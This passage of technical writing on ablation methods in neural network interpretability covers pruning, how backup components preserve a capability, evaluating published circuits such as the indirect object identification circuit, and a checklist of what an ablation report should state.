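For pruning, the total effect is the right measure, because the smaller network will always run without the removed parts. Any compensation is useful, and any disruption from an unusual state does real harm. But an engineer has to test the removals together. In the worked example, removing J alone loses 0.10 and removing H alone loses 0.40, but removing H after J loses another 0.75. An engineer who removed every component with an individual loss below 0.5 would remove both and lose 0.85.

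Removing a capability is harder, because one remaining route may be enough to preserve it. A developer has to look for backups after each removal, as conditional co-ablation does, and test prompts beyond those used to find the components. The damage should also be specific to the capability. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and their documented backups, the model's predictions on unrelated text changed by a KL divergence of 0.09, compared with 0.24 when they removed random heads in place of the backups. Even an accurate causal analysis may not identify the best place to intervene. Mueller cites a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the locations such methods identify are not reliably the best places to edit a model's parameters.

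A published circuit needs evidence about both the intact network and its response to damage. Gong and colleagues found a mismatch even in the documented circuit for indirect object identification. When the name movers were removed, the drop in logit difference in the circuit differed by 0.30 from the drop in the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing a proposed circuit on a wide range of prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle, while noising all components outside it. High performance alone is not enough, because a circuit can match the full model by leaving out some helpful components along with the ones that normally oppose them. High performance also doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest one possible.

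To understand how a model will generalise, Mueller recommends including some components that affect only intermediate results. For pruning or editing, the components that affect the output may be enough. Each connection in a published diagram is best read as a claim about only the two components it joins, since a chain of connections does not guarantee that the first component affects the last.

A report of an ablation should state:

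- the prompts, the measure, the clean score and how much the results vary between prompts
- the replacement value, the data it came from and the result with a second replacement
- the direct and total effects, and whether the normalisation was free or frozen
- which later components changed, with their contributions before and after
- which components the researchers ablated together, how they chose them and how they matched the controls
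- any checks for hidden pathways
- whether the claim is that the component does the work in the intact network, or that the network cannot do without it
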